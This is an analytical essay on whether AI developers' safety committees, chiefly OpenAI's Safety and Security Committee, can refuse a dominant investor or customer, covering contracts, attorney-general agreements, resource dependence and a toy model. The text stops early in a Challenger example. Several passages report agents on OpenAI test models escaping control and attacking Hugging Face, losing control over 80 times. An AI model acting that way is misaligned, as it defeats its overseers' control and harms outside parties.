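# Whether an AI developer's safety body can refuse its largest customer or investor

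## What a refusal is and how a customer or investor can press against it

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have a safety body, which is a board, committee or trust with a say over whether a model goes on sale and what customers may do with it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a committee of directors, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a trust that elects most of its board. Both companies depend on a few others for money, access to buyers, and compute, meaning the specialised chips on which models train and run. A customer, investor, owner or supplier is a dominant partner if its departure or hostility would seriously damage the developer.

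Suppose a committee reads the test results for a new model and says the model is not ready. The company that pays for the developer's computers needs the model for a product and wants it this month. The committee may have final authority under its founding documents, but whether its refusal stands also depends on how the company can respond, and the company usually has considerable leverage.

### Refusal, delay and use restriction

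A refusal is a decision not to release a product, or not to supply it for a given use, even though a partner wants it. Developers drop models for many reasons, including cost and poor performance, so shelving a model that no partner wanted does not show that a developer can turn a partner down.

A delay is a refusal that lasts until the developer has met stated conditions. OpenAI describes its committee's power as "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Delays are easier to ask for than outright refusals and probably easier to weaken, because a partner that cannot overturn the decision can still argue about the conditions, such as how many more tests the model needs and who certifies that it has passed them.

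Under a use restriction, the developer still sells the product but bars a customer from using it for one named purpose. The restriction can be a term in the contract, which the developer relies on the customer to honor. It can also be a limit built into the model or the service around it, which works without the customer's goodwill for as long as the developer runs the service. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned use restrictions.

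A refusal is enforceable if someone has the legal or practical power to make others obey it. It is credible if the customer or investor expects it to hold under pressure. A refusal can be either one without the other.

OpenAI's board is the best-known example of a body that had formal power but could not make its decision last. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without first telling Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Four days later he had his job back. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, recorded these events in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) and noted that Microsoft had no right to appoint a director. The parallel is imperfect because the directors' decision was about a person rather than a model, but they held the power outright and still lost the use of it within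 a week.

A promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closer to the opposite case. On the day in November 2026 when the company's shares began trading, he said that it would take as long as necessary over the training and release of its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The message gives outsiders no right to hold the company to this promise. It is hard to know whether any partner believes it, but one might, because Amodei tied it to the company's finances, which were strong. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the offering and a private share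 sale alongside it raised another $107.3 billion.

### The partners and their means of pressure

The CMA examined three sources of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI: its investment and involvement in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights over intellectual property. It distinguished material influence, the ability to sway a company's policy, from control, the ability to determine it. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, and it acknowledged that there is no bright line between the two. The finding settled a question of merger law, but it offers a safety body limited reassurance, because a partner can make a refusal very expensive without controlling the developer.

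An investor's influence comes mainly from the next payment, since money already paid is hard to take back. A developer that expects to need another round of funding has a reason to keep its investor content. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Investors can also ask for seats on the board. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to the CMA, but Microsoft never used the right and the 2023 agreements dropped it.

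A partner's interests can reach the board without any such right. In 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that buy enough from OpenAI to be featured on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this a possible conflict of interest but did not point to any decision it had affected.

An owner has less need to persuade, because it can replace the directors or the managers. A safety body inside the company then has only as much authority as the owner chooses to leave it. Musk's own AI developer, xAI, has had such an owner since he made it part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

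Cloud companies that rent compute to a developer can cut or slow the supply. In January 2025, staff of the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They warned that a cloud company might limit its partner's computing resources, but did not claim that this had happened. They also found that a developer could not easily leave, because several contracts restricted work with rival clouds and moving from one kind of chip to another can take a long time.

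A supplier can press on a developer without doing anything, because the developer has to keep paying it. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that the commentator thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A model that the company holds back earns nothing towards these payments. Anthropic's total commitments come to about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. At its third-quarter pace, the company would take in about $68 billion in a year. With its cash reserves, it could plainly afford to hold one model back for a month or two, but a long run of delays would be harder to afford.

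Some partners may be able to go ahead on their own after a refusal. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026), but the terms of such a licence determine whether it covers a model that the safety body has held back. A partner can also learn to build a substitute. The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had access to sensitive technical information about their partners' models and methods, which they could use to develop competing models. Another option is to hire people who know how to build such a model. In March 2024 Microsoft acquired certain assets of Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and hired some of its former employees. The CMA reviewed the transaction as a merger. After a move like that, a safety body can keep all its written powers even though the company has lost much of its staff.

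Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models brought in 48% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that these companies also sell their own models and could favour them in pricing, placement, integration or access to compute. Anthropic's dependence on single customers looks milder. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the same nine months, and none accounted for more than 10%, whereas the two largest accounted for 12% each in 2025. Google and Amazon are shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a dispute with either over one model could spread to all three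 relationships.

Any buyer can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and how serious that threat is depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if the relationship ends. OpenAI and Microsoft both have more options than they used to. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes how OpenAI won the right to sell all its products through any cloud company, after Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in it, while Microsoft had begun to work with Anthropic. OpenAI therefore now has less to fear from displeasing Microsoft, but Microsoft also has less reason to put up with a wait. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

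Unlike other customers, a government can also use its legal powers against a developer. Anthropic's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in public procurement and adverse visa decisions among the risks of its public positions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar its products from government work. In summer 2026 Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, as Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro. That order restricted supply rather than compelling it, but it suggests how fast a government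 can change what a developer sells.

### The corporate forms

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so a nonprofit parent can choose who runs its company without asking the investors. OpenAI has this structure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The separation between the two boards is limited, because according to Not For Private Gain, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026.

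A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as the stockholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States, describes a balance among the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A duty to balance these interests allows directors to refuse a profitable release but does not require them to. On safety and security questions, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission.

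A company can also issue classes of shares with different voting rights, so that its largest investors need not have the most votes. At Anthropic, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That share lapses after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect four of the seven directors. Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, receive Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. (OpenAI also has a Class N stock, but its nonprofit uses it to control the company.) Anthropic's arrangement gives partners very little voting power over the board. The trustees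 have no direct say over any particular release, since they act through the directors they elect, and on thezvi's reading the founders and employees together can overrule them.

A board committee is a small group of directors with a particular task and whatever powers the board or a contract gives it. The most important power is an approval right, which means that an action needs the committee's consent to go ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has this right over the company's safety-related actions.

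### Five questions to ask of any refusal

1. Did the safety body know in time? A committee that learns of a danger after the release has nothing left to refuse. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI's committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

2. Had it the authority? A right to be consulted is much weaker than an approval right. Scope matters too, because power over public releases may not extend to training, to use inside the company, or to a contract with one customer.

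3. Could the partner go ahead anyway? If it has a copy of the model and a right to use it, the refusal binds only the developer's own sales. A rival's model of similar quality leaves the refusal standing but gives the partner most of what it wanted.

4. Could the partner remove or punish those who refused? Punishment can fall on the directors, who may lose their seats, or on the company, which may lose money, compute or contracts. The prospect of it can work before anyone refuses anything. A committee that expects to lose may never say no, and from the outside its silence looks just like satisfaction with the product.

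5. Could anyone outside enforce the refusal? The candidates are courts, regulators and public officials. California's attorney general, for instance, can take a dispute over the memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But an outsider has to find out that there was a refusal to enforce, and committees work in private. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted a release, on the ground that its proceedings were confidential. He disclosed its delays the following year, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit.

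## The case that written powers can make a refusal binding

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best test case for the view that written powers can bind. Two state attorneys general have made OpenAI promise to preserve the committee's powers and can go to court if the company breaks that promise.

The view rests on three premises. First, a company can state in writing who makes safety decisions, clearly enough that nobody else can claim that power when a decision becomes expensive. Second, it can give that power to people who have no obligations to its investors. Third, somebody outside the company can force it to follow those people's decisions. If all three are true, an investor who dislikes a refusal can still withhold money but cannot get the model released.

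Under this argument, committee members do not need to be brave to refuse an investor. If the rules forbid them to consider an investor's losses, they can tell an investor who threatens to leave that they may not act on the threat. The same rules help if a stockholder later sues over lost profit, because the directors did what the company's charter required. Investors can also learn the rules before they put money in. An investor who knows that a committee may delay a launch can ask for a lower price, or avoid building a product around a single release date, and then has less reason to fight a delay.

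Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the SSC, holds a similar view. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quotes him as saying that the committee can ask for delays until OpenAI meets certain conditions, and he later testified that nobody had pushed back when it asked for them. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, made the committee's authority a condition of accepting OpenAI's new structure. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he had secured ensured that safety would have priority.

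Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, agrees in part. He co-signed the Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which ranks the approval right over safety decisions as the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. He also signed the coalition's much more critical September 2026 review.

### From a board resolution to a promise to two states

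The SSC began as an advisory group to OpenAI's full board. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Kolter became chair, and the other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Altman left the committee that year. Company leaders would brief the members on the safety tests of major models, and the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". That wording leaves unclear whether the committee could refuse a launch that the other directors supported.

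The nonprofit's board gave the SSC its authority in a written consent adopted on 15 September 2024. A board can usually withdraw what it has granted, so at that stage the SSC's power to refuse depended on the directors' goodwill.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The two states' attorneys general supervise charities and could have objected. After more than a year of review and bargaining, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and accepted 20 conditions, by the coalition's count. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He was probably right about the powers, but the two attorneys general could now hold OpenAI to them.

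This episode is good evidence that outsiders can make a developer accept limits, since two state officials obtained a different structure from the one OpenAI had proposed. However, their leverage came from OpenAI's need for their agreement, and they lost most of it when the restructuring closed in October 2025. The nonprofit's control also narrowed, from the management of the whole business to safety and security decisions and the choice of the company's directors.

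### The California memorandum, clause by clause

Clause 8 of the memorandum between the California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025, requires the company's certificate of incorporation to say that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", a phrase broad enough to cover the needs of a customer or a cloud supplier. The provision also applies to the SSC's decisions.

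Clause 8 cannot exclude an argument for release that appeals to the mission. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is among the better ways to make it safe. A manager could add that the mission needs compute, and that the compute comes from the partner who wants the model. A director who sincerely accepted either argument could vote for the launch without breaking the rule.

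Clause 9 requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC its "effective approval right" over safety and security. The right must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, so its extent depends on what OpenAI was already doing in private. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendment but is not a party to it. If the company broke the contract, the nonprofit's board would have to act against a company that most of the board's members also direct.

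Under clause 10, the chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not sit on the company's board. He can attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the board receives. These rights help him only as far as the board is informed. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". If managers did not take that to the board, Kolter would not have learned of it through clause 10. Clause 13 gives the nonprofit access to the company's research, models and staff, but the nonprofit has to know what to ask for.

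Under clause 11, the committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own risk policy. Otherwise, management could answer any refusal with test results showing that the model was within those limits. But halting a release is the strongest measure the clause names, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI was still testing. Clause 9 extends the committee's oversight to development, but this may not include the right to stop a training run.

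The nonprofit must also warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. However, clause 11 commits OpenAI to keeping the power to halt releases, so he could argue that abolishing that power would breach the memorandum even if he had been warned.

Clause 19 gives him at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a sale of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move of headquarters out of California. Clause 20 lets him hire experts for the review at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto these steps, but three weeks is probably long enough to ask a court for help. Neither clause applies to an ordinary launch.

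The San Francisco court hears disputes (clause 24), and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing (clause 27). OpenAI therefore cannot end the memorandum on its own when a refusal becomes inconvenient, as it could a voluntary policy, though a future attorney general could agree to end it. No clause sets a penalty or specifies what the court may order.

Clauses 22 and 28 may give the state some further leverage. Bonta relied on OpenAI's information when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. His agreement was conditional on the company having left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 based on the new structure, and a court seems very unlikely to undo the restructuring over one disputed launch.

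### Delaware's parallel conditions

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions close to California's, including the nonprofit's control over appointments, the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, and the power to halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow. Not For Private Gain matches nearly every California clause to a Delaware paragraph. The minor difference it points out is that only California gets notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of the state.

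The two documents differ more in form. California's is an agreement that both sides signed, while Delaware's is the attorney general's statement that she does not object, issued after she secured commitments from the company. Delaware might still matter more in a dispute over directors' conduct, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general also represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Having two enforcers also means that OpenAI cannot escape its commitments by winning over one of them.

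### A refused launch, step by step

Suppose a large investor has built a product around OpenAI's next model and expects to have it on 1 March. In February the SSC halts the launch. Management thinks the committee is wrong.

1. The committee withholds its approval and lists the safeguards it wants. It does not have to show that the model failed a test, and its members may not count the investor's losses.

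2. Management can dispute the evidence or offer weaker safeguards. It can also argue that the remaining objection has nothing to do with safety or security and so lies outside the committee's power. This could work, because OpenAI has not published its definition of those words.

3. Management can appeal to the company's board. The directors may sympathise, but they too may consider only the mission, and the approval right belongs to the committee. If they launch anyway, the company breaks its contract with the nonprofit, and the attorney general can argue that OpenAI has also broken the memorandum.

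4. Management can appeal to the nonprofit's board, and here the refusal is most exposed. The SSC is a committee of that board, and boards can usually change who sits on their committees. The memorandum lays down what kind of director the chair must be, but it does not protect Kolter or anyone else from replacement. The full board may even be able to overrule the committee outright, depending on the terms of the 2024 consent.

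5. The investor can look for allies among the stockholders, who can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. They may remove no more than a third of them in twelve months, according to the coalition's 2025 statement, and the nonprofit appoints the successors. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the restructuring, so its opponents would have needed about nine-tenths of all the others. Even then, a director who lost his seat on the company's board could stay on the SSC. The investor can also refuse to join the next funding round, and no clause prevents that.

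6. The attorneys general can act if they hear of the dispute. If the company launches against the refusal, Bonta can go to court in San Francisco. If the committee gives way for commercial reasons, Not For Private Gain argues, both attorneys general can in principle intervene, because the nonprofit's directors have failed in their duty.

No clause requires OpenAI to report a refusal. Under clause 18, senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The SSC has no meetings of its own with his office, which might not hear until May about a launch that went ahead in March.

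Under the written powers, the refusal should hold even if management, the company's board and the investor object. It would probably not hold if a majority of the nonprofit's board wanted the launch and kept the matter private.

### Powers that outsiders cannot read

As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract behind the approval right nor the written consent of 2024. A refusal could be just as enforceable without publication, since a court can read an unpublished contract and the attorney general is entitled to a copy, but it may be less credible. An investor who does not know how far the committee's power extends may think it worth testing. The largest investors may well have asked to see the terms before they invested, in which case only the public does not know them.

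The missing definition of "safety and security" is especially important for use restrictions. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and had any say in it. Outsiders do not know who at OpenAI decides whether such a contract is a safety matter. If it is treated as one, the committee can block it and the directors may not consider the revenue. If it is treated as an ordinary sale, the directors may weigh the stockholders' interests and the committee has no approval right.

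OpenAI's published policy is little help. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and had not been revised by September 2026. The coalition points out that it therefore reflects neither the SSC's place in the nonprofit nor the power over releases that the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would update the framework.

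The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (clause 17). The coalition expected the first report around late October 2026 and asked OpenAI to state in it how the company interprets "safety and security" and when the SSC had used its powers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the report. Clause 17 requires only evidence of progress, so a report could satisfy it without mentioning any refusals.

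### Directors who serve on both boards

The premise that the people making the decision owe investors nothing fits Kolter well but most of his colleagues less well. Until September 2026 he was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, and clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to the Italian report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

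*OpenAI Report Card*, in which advocates grade OpenAI's compliance, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. The change is larger on the SSC. If the four earlier members have all stayed, two of its five members now have no vote in the company, up from one of four.

Christiano does not seem to have been appointed to approve whatever he is shown. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. Outsiders would find that standard hard to apply to a committee that works in confidence.

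The overlap between the two boards causes less legal trouble than it might seem to. A director who serves on both owes the nonprofit loyalty to the mission, and clause 8 requires him to give the mission the same priority at the company when the subject is safety. The two duties differ on everything else. A director might approve a budget that assumes a March launch, properly weighing the stockholders' interests, and the next day have to judge whether the model is safe enough to launch. Clause 8 doesn't stop the budget from influencing that judgment. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties (clause 21), which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

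Six of the ten directors also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market in September 2026, by the coalition's count. They include Vélez and Vince, two bank chiefs whose companies are OpenAI customers and who joined both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). D'Angelo's position is more delicate because OpenAI put him on the SSC itself. His company Quora runs the chatbot platform Poe, a major OpenAI customer. He also holds personal equity in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum, according to the report card.

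Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board but lets that board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. None of these customers looks like a dominant partner, since OpenAI could presumably survive without Poe or a bank. The milder worry is that people whose businesses use OpenAI's models have their own reason to want the next model soon.

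The nonprofit also has such a reason. By September 2026 its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward might bias the SSC towards speed. Clause 8 ought to exclude this consideration, since the nonprofit is a stockholder and its financial interest is among those that directors must ignore. But a court would find it hard to tell whether they had ignored it.

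The committee's lack of staff may be a greater practical weakness than any of these ties. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. The nonprofit's first full-time hires, announced in March 2026, worked mainly on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. A committee without its own staff has to rely on what the company tells it about the models. It can still refuse when that information alarms it, but it would have difficulty discovering what the company left out.

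OpenAI's agreements give the nonprofit's board the power to correct a staff shortage at the SSC. Clause 13 obliges the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a co-signer of both coalition documents, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire. He also said that the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper".

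OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition point by point, but its leaders have addressed parts of the criticism. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. On his account, the nonprofit lacks safety researchers because of how OpenAI divides the work. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the nonprofit to run laboratories, but it does not address the SSC's need for a few people who work for it rather than for the company it oversees. OpenAI has also said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which is a real task and a heavy one for a committee with no known staff of its own.

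### Who can go to court

Because the company is a PBC, its directors have a legal duty to weigh the public benefit, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, 2% was worth about $17 billion.

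A stock-market listing would greatly lower that threshold and allow many more investors to sue. Most of them would presumably have bought the shares to make money, so they are unlikely to sue in support of a refusal. It is also uncertain whether section 367 covers the rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The section concerns the duty to balance interests, and that rule leaves the directors no other interests to weigh.

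Members of the public can only petition the attorneys general. The Economic Security Project quotes Teri Olle, whose group belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urging Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Advocates argue in *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* that California case law requires, not just allows, the attorney general to ensure that a charity's assets serve their purpose. Even if they are right, he chooses when to act and on what grounds.

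Bonta has shown he is willing to sue. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

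The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention the memorandum. One likely reason is that the state is seeking civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for. Another is that the attack happened during testing, where the committee's written powers are least clear. The suit makes a threat of enforcement more believable in general, but it is weaker evidence that an attorney general would act quickly to defend a particular refusal, because it came four months after the attack and concerns harm that had already happened.

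The complaint also suggests that Bonta has trouble finding out what goes on inside OpenAI. Clause 18 was supposed to give him timely information about the company's operations, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. It adds that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

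OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled. But the dispute is about an attack that the victim had reported to the police. Either attorney general would find it much harder to discover a refusal that the nonprofit's board reversed in private.

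## The case that dependence defeats written powers

A charter can set out what a developer's directors should consider when they decide on a release, but it cannot oblige a cloud company to renew a contract or an investor to join the next funding round. People who doubt written powers therefore expect a company that cannot do without a partner to find some way of giving the partner what it wants, whoever holds the formal right to refuse.

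Organisation scholars call this idea resource dependence theory. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examined how outside constraints shape organisations, including in a case about American defence contractors and the government. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) describes the theory as arguably the most comprehensive of several accounts of organisations and their surroundings from that period.

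### From a scarce resource to a changed decision

A supplier has influence over a developer when it provides a vital resource that few others could. The developer's need for compute gives a supplier little influence if dozens of others sell the same thing. The course notes *Resource Dependence Theory* treat power and dependence as two sides of one relationship, so a cloud company's power over a developer equals the developer's dependence on it.

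Pfeffer and Salancik assume that managers care more about the organisation's long-term survival than about short-run profit, according to the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*. If so, a rule against considering profit does not remove their stronger motive. A director who ignores the stockholders can still sincerely believe that the company must survive to do any good. If the company might lose its chips by refusing a release, he can vote for the release and think that he is serving the mission.

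If both steps are right, a partner will have a say in any decision it cares about enough to put the relationship at risk. It may not have to ask, because managers who know what it wants can make choices that a rule about the final vote doesn't cover. They can schedule the safety tests so late that a delay becomes very expensive, or recruit committee members who are unlikely to object.

The argument is weakest where it moves from managers to the safety body. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, does not run OpenAI and has a university career outside it. The theory gives good reason to expect pressure on someone in his position, but much less reason to expect him to give in.

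A related idea in economics, called hold-up, helps explain when the pressure will come. Suppose a developer spends a year adapting its software to one cloud company's chips. It could have bargained with several suppliers beforehand, but now the work is worth little anywhere else. The supplier can therefore demand better terms, and the developer will accept almost anything that costs less than starting again. FTC staff were referring to this sort of investment when they warned that moving between kinds of chip can take a long time.

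A contract signed in advance helps, but it cannot cover every future disagreement. When a developer signs a compute contract, it does not know which model its safety committee will later want to halt. A supplier can also do the developer a lot of harm without breaking the contract, for example by declining to expand capacity or to renew.

The usual remedies make the organisation less dependent. In the lecture notes' example, a car maker buys an iron mine to secure a steady supply, even though the purchase makes little sense as a way to mine iron cheaply. OpenAI's right to sell through any cloud company is a milder remedy of the same sort.

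Hold-up can work against the partner too. A company that has designed its products around one developer's models has made its own investment, and it may have no good substitute when a committee halts the next model. The side that would lose less by leaving has the advantage, and it is not always the richer side.

### A small model with invented numbers

A simple inequality captures the choice. A refusal stands if

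q × L < d × P + R

Here L is the loss if the partner retaliates, and q is the chance that it does. P is the penalty for giving way, such as a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, and d is the chance that someone imposes it. R is the value of refusing, mainly the harm it prevents. The left side is the expected loss from refusing. The right side is the expected loss from giving way, including the harm that refusing would have prevented.

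The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary. At the start L is 12, q is 0.5, P is 10, d is 0.1 and R is 2.

| Case | q × L | d × P + R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6 | 3 | The safety body gives way |
| d rises from 0.1 to 0.6 | 6 | 8 | The refusal stands |
| L falls from 12 to 4 | 2 | 3 | The refusal stands |

With the other starting numbers unchanged, the result changes if d rises above 0.4, L falls below 6 or q falls below 0.25. The developer can therefore change the result by cutting its potential loss by a little more than half, without becoming independent of its partner. A harsher penalty would also work, but P would have to exceed 40 if the chance of imposing it stayed at one in ten, and a court cannot take more from a part-time director than he has.

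Much of the disagreement about written powers concerns which of these quantities a rule can change. Clause 8 of OpenAI's memorandum with California requires directors to disregard stockholders' losses, which in effect sets L to zero for the vote. A director who obeyed would refuse whenever he thought refusing had any value. Sceptics reply that the loss still exists and can influence the manager who decides what the committee sees, or the people who can reverse its decision afterwards, as happened to OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

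R is the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose a committee sees a 1% chance that a model will do damage worth 1,000. R is then 10, and the refusal stands (6 against 11). If the committee puts the chance at 0.1%, R is 1 and it gives way (6 against 2). Nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so a partner can win without threatening the members, by changing how they read the evidence.

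The inequality does not account for the partner's own incentives. Retaliation hurts the partner too, so q depends on its alternatives to the developer. A partner with no alternative may have to accept the refusal. R also depends on the partner's options, because a refusal prevents little harm if the partner can use the model without consent, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

The model also leaves out how each decision affects later ones. A committee that gives way teaches the partner that pressure works, which raises q the next time. A committee that refuses and survives may find later refusals easier. The model also assumes that one person bears every loss. At a real developer, the company would suffer most of L, while the committee's members might face P themselves. A member with a secure job elsewhere could find it much easier to refuse than the starting numbers imply.

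### The night before Challenger's launch

The clearest historical case is Morton Thiokol, which built the solid rocket motors for NASA's space shuttle. It had the power to refuse NASA, its main customer, and used it, but withdrew the refusal within hours. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each motor, because cold makes the rubber harder and slower to seal. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past a seal on that flight.

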